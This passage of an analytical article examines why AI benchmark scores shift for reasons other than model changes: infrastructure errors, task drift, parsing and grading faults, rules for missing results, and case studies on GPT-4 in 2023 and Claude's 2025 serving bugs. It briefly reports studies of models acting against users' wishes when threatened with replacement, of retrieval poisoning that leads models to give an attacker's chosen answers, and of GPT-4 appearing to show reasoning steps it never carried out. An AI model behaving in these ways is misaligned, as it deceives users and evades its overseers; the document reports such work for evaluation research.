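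That is far more than the 5.8% in Anthropic's strictest configuration, but the two figures aren't comparable because Anthropic ran one model on one cluster, whereas Buchanan and colleagues worked with many combinations of models, scaffolds and providers, and give a single total for all the causes. The figure still gives an idea of how much careless counting could lower a score. If 27% of all trials were invalid and the harness counted them as failures, an agent that passed 80% of its valid trials would score about 58%.

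Buchanan and colleagues graded the timed-out trials on whatever the agent had left behind, and 11.8% of them passed. An agent can finish the job and still be checking its work when the time runs out, so a harness that gives every timeout a zero discards some correct solutions. Timeouts ended more than half of the failed trials on the repaired version of the benchmark, and the share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI as the scaffold to 68% with Claude Code.

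This method can't distinguish a slow agent from a slow provider, because it classifies trials by what ended them. If an API takes twice as long to reply one evening, some agents will hit the time limit while working normally, and the method will attribute those timeouts to the agents.

Speed can greatly affect the score. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2, the benchmark's standard scaffold, under the normal time limit. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. The experiment compared scaffolds, so it doesn't measure the effect of a slow API.

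### Tools and packages that stop working

Agent tasks often depend on things the evaluation team doesn't control, such as software packages, public APIs and web pages. If one of these changes, the task can break. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift. For example, an agent tries to install a package that no longer exists, fails to complete the task and gets a zero. Most other tasks still work, so the model appears to have become slightly worse at a few things.

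Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, including 14 tasks that earlier audits and bug reports had not covered. Drift affected 12 of the 28. They used AI agents to gather evidence from task files, earlier trials and public bug reports, and human maintainers reviewed each proposed repair. The benchmark had gone through human review, AI-assisted review and attempts to cheat it before its release, but within months its issue trackers had more than 50 open defect reports.

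Drift seems to have lowered the agents' scores less than these numbers suggest. It was the only defect in eight of the 12 tasks. After the repairs, the average pass rate rose on one of the eight, stayed the same on another and fell on six. Most of the drops were 3 to 7 points and may be noise. In six of the eight tasks, the repair included changes to the reference solution, a fixed script that can't adapt when a package disappears. An agent can look for another version or write its own replacement, and many apparently did.

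The largest fall was in the overfull-hbox task, from 53.3% to 36.7%, where the old score had been too high. A broken environment had left the grader without the correct result to compare answers with, so it accepted outputs that the repaired grader rejects. People are less likely to notice a fault like this in a scheduled evaluation, because they investigate falling scores more readily than rising ones.

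Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on the benchmark before and after all the repairs. Scores moved by up to 12 points and agents by up to three places on the leaderboard, but the overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958. The two weakest agents lost accuracy. Of the repaired tasks, 19 were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve, so the defects had mainly lowered the scores of the stronger agents. Such defects could mislead a team tracking successive versions of a model, because a new version may be able to solve more hard tasks and still score about the same if those tasks are broken.

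A missing tool can also crash the agent itself. Buchanan and colleagues describe repairs that the AI company Z.ai had made earlier to the same benchmark. Some task environments lacked procps, a standard set of Linux programs for listing and managing processes, and Claude Code crashed without it. Z.ai reported that its environment fixes raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9% without any change to the tasks' instructions.

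The harness may also block a tool that works. Wang and Huang tested a feature of Mingbird that discourages models from repeatedly reading large files by running the same tasks with the feature on and off. A safety filter rejected all Python code that contained the word "format", so the models couldn't run their scripts in either version. The filter was meant to stop commands that erase a disk, but in Python the word usually refers to arranging text. Both versions scored 0.167, which looked like evidence that the feature had no effect. Comparing them couldn't reveal the fault because it affected both. After the repair, the scores were 0.67 with the feature off and 0.33 with it on. The feature didn't activate in any of these 12 trials, so Wang and Huang attribute the difference to chance.

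A second filter in Mingbird is especially relevant to scheduled runs. It flagged any command that contained "C:\Users", the start of the path to every working directory in the study. In unattended mode it refused such commands, because nobody was there to approve them. An engineer who tried the same task by hand could have approved the command and concluded that everything worked.

### Replies that the harness can't read

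Even when the provider and the container work, the harness has to find the answer in the model's reply. CyberMetric, another benchmark in the audit by Berriche and colleagues, has 500 multiple-choice questions. Its prompt specifies the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X is the chosen letter. Foundation-Sec, a small model specialised in cybersecurity, returned an empty reply to 490 of them. The extraction program found no letter in these replies and recorded no answer, which the scorer counted as wrong, and Foundation-Sec scored 1.0%.

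Three other models failed to answer some questions because of the prompt. Primus-Nemotron returned 401 empty replies, Gemma-4 copied the placeholder on 404 questions, and Primus-Merged continued writing the instructions on 343. All four models gave valid replies after the researchers removed the placeholder. The unaffected models had a median score of 91.9%, almost 91 points above Foundation-Sec's. That gap is only a rough estimate of how much the prompt lowered Foundation-Sec's score, because it compares different models, and Foundation-Sec might score below the median even with a good prompt.

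Berriche and colleagues found that none of the eight benchmarks was meant to test compliance with an output format. The four models' empty replies are therefore a measurement fault in a test of security knowledge, even though the other six models coped with the placeholder. The same replies would be a real failure in a product that used exactly this prompt.

A harness written for one kind of model may fail with another. RedSage-Bench, also part of the audit, sets the server to stop generating at the first line break. This works for models that begin with the answer, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, with a line break in it, so the server cut it off before it had answered and it scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues removed the stop instruction, allowed enough output for the model to finish its reasoning, and stripped the reasoning before extracting the answer. Qwen3.6 then scored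 85.9% on the same questions.

If a team replaced an older model with one that reasons first, a nightly score could drop to zero that same day. The new weights would have triggered the drop, as the timing suggests, but the stop instruction would need fixing. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe a model that suddenly loses 20 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, after its developers refresh the training data. They treat the drop as a signal of regression, whatever the absolute score. But they also warn that a model can fail dramatically if the harness uses a prompt format that doesn't match its training, so the drop alone can't establish that the model got worse.

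A harness can also produce wrong scores by leaving settings unspecified. The paper that introduced CyberMetric specifies random sampling, in which the model sometimes picks a less likely next word. The published program doesn't set this, so it uses the server's default, which in practice means always choosing the most likely word. Primus-Merged scored 17.2% that way and 57.2% with the documented settings, mainly because random sampling made it follow the answer format more often. A server update that changed the default could move this model's score by 40 points without any change to its weights or the evaluation code. For eight of the other nine models, the score changed by 3 points or less.

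Sometimes a reply contains the correct answer but the extraction rule misses it. RedSage-Bench's program applies several rules to the same stored replies, so any difference between the resulting scores comes from the rules. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% under a rule that requires the whole reply to match the correct answer, but 80.0% under one that only requires the reply to begin with it, because the model often gave the right letter and then explained it.

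### Graders that reject correct answers

Grading faults are hard to notice because the trial finishes, the reply is complete, the grader returns a valid verdict and the error count stays at zero. For example, overly strict grading on CORE-Bench looked like a limit on Opus 4.5's ability until someone examined the tasks.

Anthropic's guide also describes a fault that METR discovered in its time horizon benchmark, which measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. Models like Claude failed because they followed the instructions and stopped at the target, while models that ignored the target and kept optimising did better. With a grader like this, a new version of a model that follows instructions more closely can score lower than the old one.

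In the Terminal-Bench audit, the most common defect was a mismatch between the instructions and the grader, which affected 16 of the 28 tasks. In query-optimize, for example, the grader required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. Pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50% after repairs, mostly to the grader. The pass rate on one of them, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80%. The old graders had often rejected valid solutions.

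Buchanan and colleagues explain that this kind of defect can appear after release even if the grader never changes. Designers make assumptions about how an agent will solve a task, and better models find valid solutions the designers didn't anticipate. A grader that was accurate for last year's model can therefore become too strict for this year's, and the improvement may look like a decline in the nightly scores.

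Benchmarks often share grading code between tasks, so one bug can affect many results. Buchanan and colleagues also applied their method to 34 tasks from an early version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from other benchmarks. A manual review found two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 of the 34. One grader ran the agent's program twice, so it could fail a correct program that, for example, moved a file on the first run and couldn't find it on the second.

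### Failures that the model helps to cause

Some failures depend on both the model and the environment. Terminal-Bench's bn-fit-modify task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Anthropic observed that some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but under a tight limit it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models implement the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

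The failed trial could be called an infrastructure fault, because the system killed the container before the agent could answer, and many human data scientists would have begun by installing the same packages. But every model had the same container, and some chose an approach that worked in it, so the failure can also be seen as evidence of how the model behaves when resources are scarce. Anthropic considers it legitimate to test agents under either tight or generous limits, but argues that a single score is hard to interpret if nobody states which limits applied.

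The cause of a score change between two nights depends on what else changed in that time. Each case in the table would produce the same log entry, a container killed during installation.

| What changed since the previous run | Why the container now runs out of memory | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The new version installs packages where the old one wrote its own code | Weights change |
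| The memory limit | The same installation no longer fits | Measurement artefact |
| The packages | Their latest versions need more memory | Measurement artefact |

It is also possible that nothing changed. A model that sometimes installs the packages and sometimes doesn't will run out of memory on some nights and not on others. Repeated trials help identify the cause. If one model runs out of memory in nine trials out of ten and another never does in identical containers, the first model's choices are part of the cause. A faulty machine would affect both models about equally if the scheduler assigned their trials to machines at random.

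For a single score, the purpose of the test matters more. If customers will run the agent in small containers, running out of memory is a failure that matters to them, but if the limit is an accident of the evaluation team's cluster, the failure has little to do with the model's skill at statistics. It also matters whether the agent could have discovered the limit and planned for it.

A task should at least be possible within its limits. When a limit caused trouble, Buchanan and colleagues generally set it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. If a task doesn't meet this standard, a failure for lack of memory is best treated as a fault in the task. If it does, the model had a workable alternative, which strengthens the case for attributing the failure to the model's behaviour. This isn't conclusive, because the solution that fits may be one that few competent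 programmers would think of first. The 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues revised do not include bn-fit-modify.

The label also affects how models rank. If a team removes every out-of-memory trial as an infrastructure error, a model that habitually installs heavy packages loses no points for it. Counting every such trial as a failure means that a model also loses points for brief memory spikes it could not have foreseen. The method that Buchanan and colleagues used to analyse failures could treat wasted time and wasted memory differently, because it grades an agent that runs out of time on what it left behind, while an agent that runs out of memory and crashes its sandbox would presumably drop out of the analysis. A team can avoid choosing in advance by giving these trials their own category and storing the memory limit, the peak memory use and the command running when the container died.

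## How should missing results be counted?

A team that puts crashed trials in their own category still has to decide how they affect the score. Suppose infrastructure errors end 30 of the 200 trials planned for a nightly run, and the model passes 102 of the other 170. In the formulas below, N is the number of planned trials, V the number with a valid outcome, K the number of passes, and M the number of missing trials (N − V).

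| What the team assumes about the 30 missing trials | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it leaves them out | K / V = 102 / 170 | 60% |
| All would have failed (lower bound) | K / N = 102 / 200 | 51% |
| All would have passed (upper bound) | (K + M) / N = 132 / 200 | 66% |

Counting errors as failures gives the lower bound. This score equals the pass rate on valid trials multiplied by the completion rate, here 60% × 85% = 51%, so it falls if either the model or the pipeline gets worse. If all 200 trials finished the night before and the model passed 120, its pass rate on valid trials was 60% on both nights, but a chart of this score shows a nine-point drop.

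Whatever caused the errors, the score would have been between 51% and 66% if nothing had broken. These bounds are M / N apart, which is 15 points here. A confidence interval instead describes how much a score varies by chance. A larger suite narrows the confidence interval, but if 15% of trials keep failing, the bounds stay 15 points apart even with 20,000 trials.

The bounds can still settle some comparisons. If the model had passed only 80 of the 170 valid trials, the bounds would be 40% and 55%. Both are below the previous night's 60%, so the missing trials couldn't explain the whole drop, although chance might explain the rest.

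### When missing results make a model look safer

Counting missing trials as failures can make a model look better in a safety test, even though this default may seem cautious because it makes a capable model look worse. Suppose a test sends 200 dangerous requests and normally finds 10 harmful answers, a rate of 5%. One night, 100 of the requests never run, and the other 100 produce five harmful answers. The grader marks the 100 empty replies as harmless, so the reported rate falls to 5 out of 200, or 2.5%, although the rate among the requests that ran is still 5%.

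Leaving out the missing requests gives 5 out of 100, the usual 5%. Counting them all as harmless gives a lower bound of 5 out of 200, or 2.5%, and counting them all as harmful gives an upper bound of 105 out of 200, or 52.5%. This run alone can't rule out the upper bound, though nobody would expect all 100 missing requests to produce harmful answers. If all 200 requests failed and were counted as harmless, the rate would be 0%, the best possible result, which a team is less likely to investigate than a bad one.

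The same outage can make the model look safer on one measure and more dangerous on another, even when both measure the same behaviour. Suppose the team also tracks refusals, and the model normally refuses the other 190 requests, or 95%. If it refuses 95 of the 100 requests that run, and the empty replies count towards the total but not as refusals, the refusal rate drops to 47.5%.

A zero in a log may also mean that nobody took the measurement. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, test whether an attacker can plant false passages among retrieved documents to mislead a model that answers questions from them. In one condition, the model always receives six planted passages. The program doesn't recount them and logs 0.000, which Lee and Kim explain means "not measured". Anyone who averaged the logged values without reading the explanation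 would conclude that the model had seen no planted passages.

### When errors can be left out

Whether the 60% in the first example is a good estimate depends on why the 30 trials are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases.

Results are missing completely at random if the errors have nothing to do with the task or the answer. For example, an outage might block every new call for ten minutes, causing 30 trials to fail in a 200-trial run that takes its tasks in random order. The remaining 170 trials are then a random sample of the 200, and leaving out the failed ones reduces precision only slightly.

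Results are called "missing at random", a confusing name, if errors are more common on some tasks than others but something the team has recorded explains the difference. Suppose 60 of the 200 tasks are long, and all 30 errors occur in long tasks because they run for longer and so are more exposed to machine failures. The model passes 96 of the 140 short tasks and 6 of the 30 long tasks that finish. The simple pass rate is still 60%, but it gives long tasks too little weight. If the model would have passed the same 20% of all 60 long tasks, it would have passed 12, and its score would have been (96 + 12) / 200, or 54%. This correction works if, among the long tasks, the errors were unrelated to whether the model would have passed.

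Results are missing not at random if the errors depend on the outcome, even after accounting for what the team has recorded. Anthropic's study of memory limits is an example, because most of the trials that crashed had been heading for a wrong answer. In a case like that, 51% would be closer to the truth than 60%. The bias can also go the other way, for example if a model's correct answers tend to be long and long replies are more likely to break the connection.

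Errors that affect API calls at random can still bias a score if the length of a trial is related to its outcome, as *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) points out. Suppose every call has a 1% chance of ending the trial, and a model makes 10 calls when it succeeds but 50 when it fails. The errors then remove about 10% of the successes and 40% of the failures, so a model that would have passed 60% of all trials passes 69% of the trials that remain.

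The team can't tell from a single run's scores which of these cases applies, because 102 passes and 30 errors are consistent with any true result from 51% to 66%. Rerunning the 30 missing trials gives more information. If 18 of them pass, the score is 120 out of 200, or 60%. The team should rerun only the trials that ended in errors, since retrying wrong answers would raise the score. As with a backfill, this works only if the model hasn't changed since the original run.

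Repeating a trial can also remove some of the model's behavior from the results. If an agent crashes its sandbox whenever it takes a certain approach, and the harness retries until a trial finishes, the final results will contain only the trials in which the agent took a different approach.

### Two studies that examined their errors

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how features of a scenario, such as a threat to replace the AI, affect how often a model does something its users wouldn't approve of. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments. About 6% of samples failed, and another 1% failed at first but succeeded after an automatic retry.

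Järviniemi and colleagues scanned the error messages and traced over 95% of the failures to external infrastructure, such as the step that fetches an API key. When they inspected the errors by hand, the failures seemed to cluster in time, with all new runs failing for a short period before the failures stopped completely. They therefore expect that most failures happened before the model had produced any output, in which case its behaviour couldn't have caused them. This is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it or report how many failed samples already contained output.

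The remaining errors are at most 5% of the 6%, or about 0.3% of all samples. Even if the model had misbehaved in all of them, a measured rate of 2% would rise only to about 2.3%. The program also chose the features of each scenario at random, so an outage should have removed a similar mix of scenarios with and without a threat, leaving the comparison between them roughly unchanged.

Clustering is more of a problem for a nightly chart. An average loss of 6% over 100 nights of 200 trials could mean 12 missing trials every night, or 120 missing trials on ten nights and none on the other 90. In the second case, the chart has ten very unreliable points.

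Lee and Kim could test whether errors were related to outcomes because their models answered the same questions with and without planted passages. In one combination, GPT-4o-mini with the retrieval system ColBERT, 271 of 2,982 questions (9.1%) still ended in API errors after several reruns with planted passages. Without planted passages, those 271 questions had run without errors, and GPT-4o-mini had answered 38.4% of them correctly, compared with 39.5% of the others. A difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78), so the errors don't seem to have fallen on unusually hard or easy questions.

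With only 271 questions in one group, the check could have missed a true difference of about 7 points. Those questions are only 9.1% of the total, though, so a difference that large would change the overall rate by less than one point. However, both percentages are higher than the 37.9% that Lee and Kim report elsewhere for the same model and condition. An overall rate should lie between the rates of its two parts, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch.

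Lee and Kim call the check necessary but not sufficient, because it can't reveal errors that depend on how the model responds to the attack. GPT-4o-mini gave the attacker's chosen answer on 19.2% of the 2,711 questions that ran, the highest rate of the five models with ColBERT. Over all 2,982 questions, its rate could be between 17.5% and 26.6%. The next model, Qwen2.5-72B, had 17.7%, so GPT-4o-mini would still be the most easily misled unless almost none of the missing questions had produced the attacker's answer.

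Lee and Kim also limited all their before-and-after comparisons for this combination to the same 2,711 questions. A scheduled evaluation can likewise use its own history to check whether the tasks with no valid result tonight usually have a different pass rate from the rest, and to compare tonight's 170 valid trials with last night's results on the same 170 tasks.

### Why researchers use different rules

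Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, test 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing exams for doctors, nurses and other health professions. They count every refusal, unreadable reply, server error and missing item as wrong, so that every model has the same denominator and none can raise its score by declining hard questions. They also argue that a licensing exam measures correct answers, not knowing when to abstain.

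The argument about declining is strong for refusals, which are the model's own behavior, but weaker for server errors. If one model loses more questions to a bad connection than another, their scores have the same denominator, but the difference between them partly reflects connection quality. The scoring program stores an error description with each failed item, so an analyst with those files could later separate refusals from server errors.

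Counting missing answers as wrong can also overstate a result that is the difference between two scores. Xun and colleagues measured how much models gain from images by asking the same questions with the images removed. In a small fraction of these cases, OpenAI's GPT-5 models returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing. Counting those replies as wrong lowers the score without images, which makes the images look more useful. Xun and colleagues examined this separately by forcing the models to guess.

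*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) studies what happens to a company's software when it moves from one OpenAI model to the next. Xu and Wu asked each of three models 900 questions 50 times. They leave API errors out of the denominator and report them separately. They count refusals, cut-off replies and answers in the wrong format as failures, because a reply that a program can't read is no more useful to it than a wrong one.

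They never needed the rule for API errors, because their program repeated each failed call until it succeeded. Their final table lists zero API errors among 135,000 responses, but this doesn't show how often the service failed. A nightly evaluation that used the same approach would have a full set of results after every outage, so its operators would need a separate record of retries to detect the outage.

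The rule for format failures mattered much more. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow detailed instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,352 format failures in 15,000 responses, compared with 771 for GPT-5.5. IFBench has a strict check and a looser one that ignores some differences in formatting. The middle row of the table is calculated from the response counts that Xu and Wu publish.

| Treatment of format failures | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change in points |
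|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (strict check) | 64.6% | 60.7% | −3.9 |
| Leave out of the denominator | 68.1% | 66.8% | −1.4 |
| Accept (looser check) | 69.8% | 69.8% | −0.04 |

The same responses show a clear decline, a small one or practically none, depending on how they are scored. Xu and Wu conclude that the decline is mostly in exact compliance with the format. A company whose software needs that format has a real problem with the new model, but one whose staff read the replies may not notice a difference. A badly formatted answer, unlike a dropped connection, is the model's own output, so excluding it removes evidence about the model.

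Lee and Kim also treat API connection errors differently from replies that run out of space. They exclude the errors, but count replies from GPT-OSS-120B that exceeded the 256-token output limit as "drift", meaning an answer that is neither correct nor the attacker's. Between 14% and 23% of the model's replies on the main question set exceeded the limit, so its high drift rate is partly due to the limit.

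*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard et al., 2026) had far more missing results. The researchers gave ten models the records of 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg and compared the models' diagnoses with those of specialist panels. Claude models accepted at most 100 images per request, but one patient's record had 1,272. The researchers had already reduced long scans to 90 frames, partly to get more answers from Claude. The Claude models still returned a diagnosis for about 65% of cases, while Google's models returned one for more than 99%.

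Bassett and colleagues scored each model only on the cases it answered. They expected providers to relax their image limits within two years, and they noted that the share of unanswered cases depends on how many CT and MRI scans a sample contains. Scoring unanswered cases as zero would have cut the Claude scores by about a third. Because the scales run from 1 to 5, a missing answer would also have counted as worse than the worst possible diagnosis.

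These are good reasons if the question is how well a model diagnoses the patients it can process. But the missing cases are mainly those with many scans, so Claude's average covers a different mix of patients than Google's. Leaving these patients out raises Claude's average if they are harder to diagnose and lowers it if they are easier. The number of images is known for every case, so comparing all the models only on the cases they all answered would remove this difference. The missing third would itself have been an important result for a hospital choosing software in October 2025.

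A team looking for a model's weaknesses might even have reason to count timeouts as correct. If it searches thousands of questions for those the model gets wrong, counting timeouts as wrong would fill its list with questions that timed out only because the server was slow. Counting them as correct keeps them off the list, but it also leaves out some questions that timed out because they are hard. The resulting pass rate would be too high to publish as a measure of the model's ability.

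Leaving out a task for every model is easier to justify than leaving out a trial for one. Xun and colleagues dropped 93 exam questions that had no usable official answer, which affected all 21 models equally. OpenAI evaluated o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which may be a similar case. If the other 23 problems could not run on its infrastructure with any model, the 477 are a fair basis for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but a weaker one for comparing them with those of a company that ran all 500.

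### What a reader needs to recompute the score

The report needs to give the numbers of planned trials, valid outcomes and passes, so that a reader can calculate all three scores in the first table. A score of "60%" alone could mean 120 passes in 200 trials or 102 in 170. The report also needs a separate count for each kind of trial without a normal answer, at least infrastructure errors, timeouts, refusals and unreadable replies, because a reader may want to exclude the infrastructure errors and keep the others.

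The report should state the rule for each kind of missing result, the number of retries, and what triggered them. The team should choose the rules before it sees the results. In the example, the choice of rule moves the score by nine points, which is enough to create or hide a decline. If the team changes a rule later, it needs to recalculate the older scores, or the chart will show a step on the day of the change.

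To compare two runs, the reader needs to know which tasks are missing, not just the totals. Ideally, this comes from a file with one row per trial, giving the task, the outcome and any error message. An empty outcome field should mean that there is no outcome, and a zero should mean that the model failed.

Counts are especially useful when the rate is zero. Järviniemi and colleagues publish the numerator and denominator for every model in every environment. Claude Opus 4.5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in 182 samples in one environment, and GPT-5.2 showed none in 2,172 samples in another. Both rates appear as 0%, but the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.6% for the first and about 0.14% for the second.

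## What do documented cases show?

Since 2023, four public disputes over whether a model had got worse have left enough evidence to check most of the claims. One was about OpenAI's GPT-4 and three were about Anthropic's Claude. None began with a run that failed to start, so they are much better evidence about grading and serving faults than about scheduling.

### GPT-4 in 2023: prime numbers and code fences

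*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. OpenAI offered both through its API as snapshots, or saved versions, so the researchers knew they were testing two different models. They asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told it to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. They also set 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site that judges answers automatically, and the share of accepted answers fell from 52% to 10%.

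Many people concluded that GPT-4 had lost ability. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some enthusiasts saw the study as proof of their own impressions, and some news reports declared that ChatGPT was becoming stupider. Zou was more cautious and said it was very difficult to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A program could therefore have scored 100% by always answering "prime", or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any mathematics. So they tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes with no factor below 30, so that the model couldn't tell from the last digit. The March version almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost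 always answered "composite".

Narayanan and Kapoor published these results as a graph. The table assumes, for illustration, that each version gave its usual answer equally often for both sets of numbers.

| Version of GPT-4 | 500 primes (measured) | 500 composites (assumed) | All 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 50% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 50% |

The 95-point drop disappears on the balanced set. The model's default guess had changed, which looks the same as a lost skill on a test where every question has the same correct answer.

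Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability (what a model can do) from behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). A model acquires most of its capability in a long and expensive first stage of training, which developers don't repeat. They then adjust its behaviour by fine-tuning, which is cheap enough to do regularly. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that GPT-4's behaviour changed and that the study contains no evidence of lost capability. In one transcript, the March version listed all the possible factors of a number and then stated that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the line between carrying out a method and pretending to is unclear.

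The programming result had a simpler cause. The prompt asked for code only, and the March version complied. The June version added code fences, which tell a chat program to display text as code. It put three backticks and the word "python" before the code and three backticks after it. The judge treated the whole reply as the program, and the fences stopped it from running. Narayanan and Kapoor criticised the study for not checking whether the code was correct. The judge did run LeetCode's tests, but a correct program inside fences still failed. In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and submitted the answers again.

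| Answers the judge accepted | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, whole reply | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, whole reply | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's programs had apparently improved even though its score fell sharply. The share that worked rose from 52% to 70%, but that is only nine more problems out of 50. The new code fences still caused problems for customers whose software expected plain code.

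The later version of the paper also contains better evidence of a real change. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count happy numbers. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.) When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 83.6% in March and 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it scored 27.0% and 32.0%. The instruction raised the score by about 57 points in March but only 3 in June, when the model usually answered that there was just one happy number. A change in the default guess can't easily explain how the March version reached 83.6%.

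This result is compatible with a change in behaviour alone, because the June version might have reasoned just as well with another prompt. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) wrote that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit the same capability. Proving this for happy numbers would require a prompt that restores the March score. What OpenAI did to cause the change is also unproved. Fine-tuning is the most likely explanation, but Narayanan and Kapoor infer it from how developers usually update chatbots. Some users had suspected OpenAI of reducing quality to save money. The company denied this, and Zaharia confirmed that the study didn't suggest it.

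A format problem can also make a model seem to have improved. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 inside an agent built with LangChain, a software toolkit, on questions that require several searches. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% in June. In one example, the March version found the right answer but didn't write it in the format the agent expected, so the agent returned a parsing error. The researchers offer this as one explanation for the difference but don't say how much of the rise it accounts for.

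In the same study, GPT-3.5's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points between March and June, but 27.9% of its answers changed, which a chart of scores would not have shown. Some of that change was ordinary randomness. On a separate opinion survey, Chen and colleagues ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot, compared with 27% between the two snapshots, so randomness explained only part of the change on the survey.

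### Claude in August and September 2025: a real decline that evaluations missed

With GPT-4, the scores made a change look larger than it was. Two years later, Anthropic's own evaluations failed to detect a change caused by three overlapping bugs in its serving software. The dates below are from Anthropic's postmortem.

| Bug | Models | Started | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with rollout until 18 September |
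| Unlikely characters appeared in replies | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The misrouting initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

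Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. When complaints jumped on 29 August, its engineers didn't immediately connect them to the load-balancing change, which looked like standard maintenance.

An ordinary evaluation can hardly detect a misrouting rate of 0.8%. If the 200-task suite from the earlier examples made one request per task, one or two requests a night would reach the wrong servers. Even if every misrouted request turned a pass into a fail, the score would fall by only 0.8 points on average. At the 16% peak, 32 requests would be misrouted. If the wrong servers lowered the pass rate on those from 80% to 60%, the score would drop by 3.2 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance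 in a single run of that size. The peak also lasted only an hour, so a run at 02:00 might have missed it. Anthropic published the share of misrouted requests but not how much worse the answers were, so the effect on a score is unknown.

Anthropic also says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes a line of broken code may see the error message, correct the line and still pass the evaluation, though a user watching it work would see the mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic admits it relied on them too heavily. It has promised to run evaluations continuously on the real production systems, specifically to catch faults like the misrouting, which suggests that the earlier evaluations didn't fully test the route that customers' requests take.

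The bug that discarded likely words was particularly hard to reproduce. When Claude writes, the software calculates a probability for each possible next word and picks from the most likely ones. To save time, it found these with an approximate method, which occasionally missed the most likely word on some of Google's TPU chips. The error depended on how many requests the chip was processing together, which operations ran before and after, and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a test that retried each failure could have hidden the bug. A workaround had masked the bug from December 2024 until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

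Users had a better chance of noticing because each sent many requests. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sends 45 independent requests has about a 30% chance that at least one goes to the wrong server. The real requests weren't independent. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one user could get several bad responses while a colleague saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted, and Anthropic describes the resulting reports as confusing and contradictory.

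An outside evaluator's result would also have depended on which service it used to access the model. On Amazon's Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it affected fewer than one request in 250,000. As far as Anthropic knows, the other two bugs didn't affect either service. An unchanged score on Vertex AI would have been accurate for that service but poor evidence against customers' complaints about Anthropic's own API.

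Anthropic revised its diagnosis several times. The 9 September entry in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists two bugs, both resolved, and mentions continuing reports about Opus 4.1. On 12 September the company added that one of the two bugs had also affected Opus 3. The 17 September postmortem adds a third bug, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. It had affected Opus 4.1 in late August, and engineers had already rolled it back on 2 September.

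In its 9 September entry, Anthropic wrote that the word-dropping bug, active from 26 August, had affected some Sonnet 4 requests. By 17 September, it had tried and failed to reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, and wrote only that the bug could have affected that model. It rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 anyway. For Opus 3, the evidence is user reports consistent with the bug.

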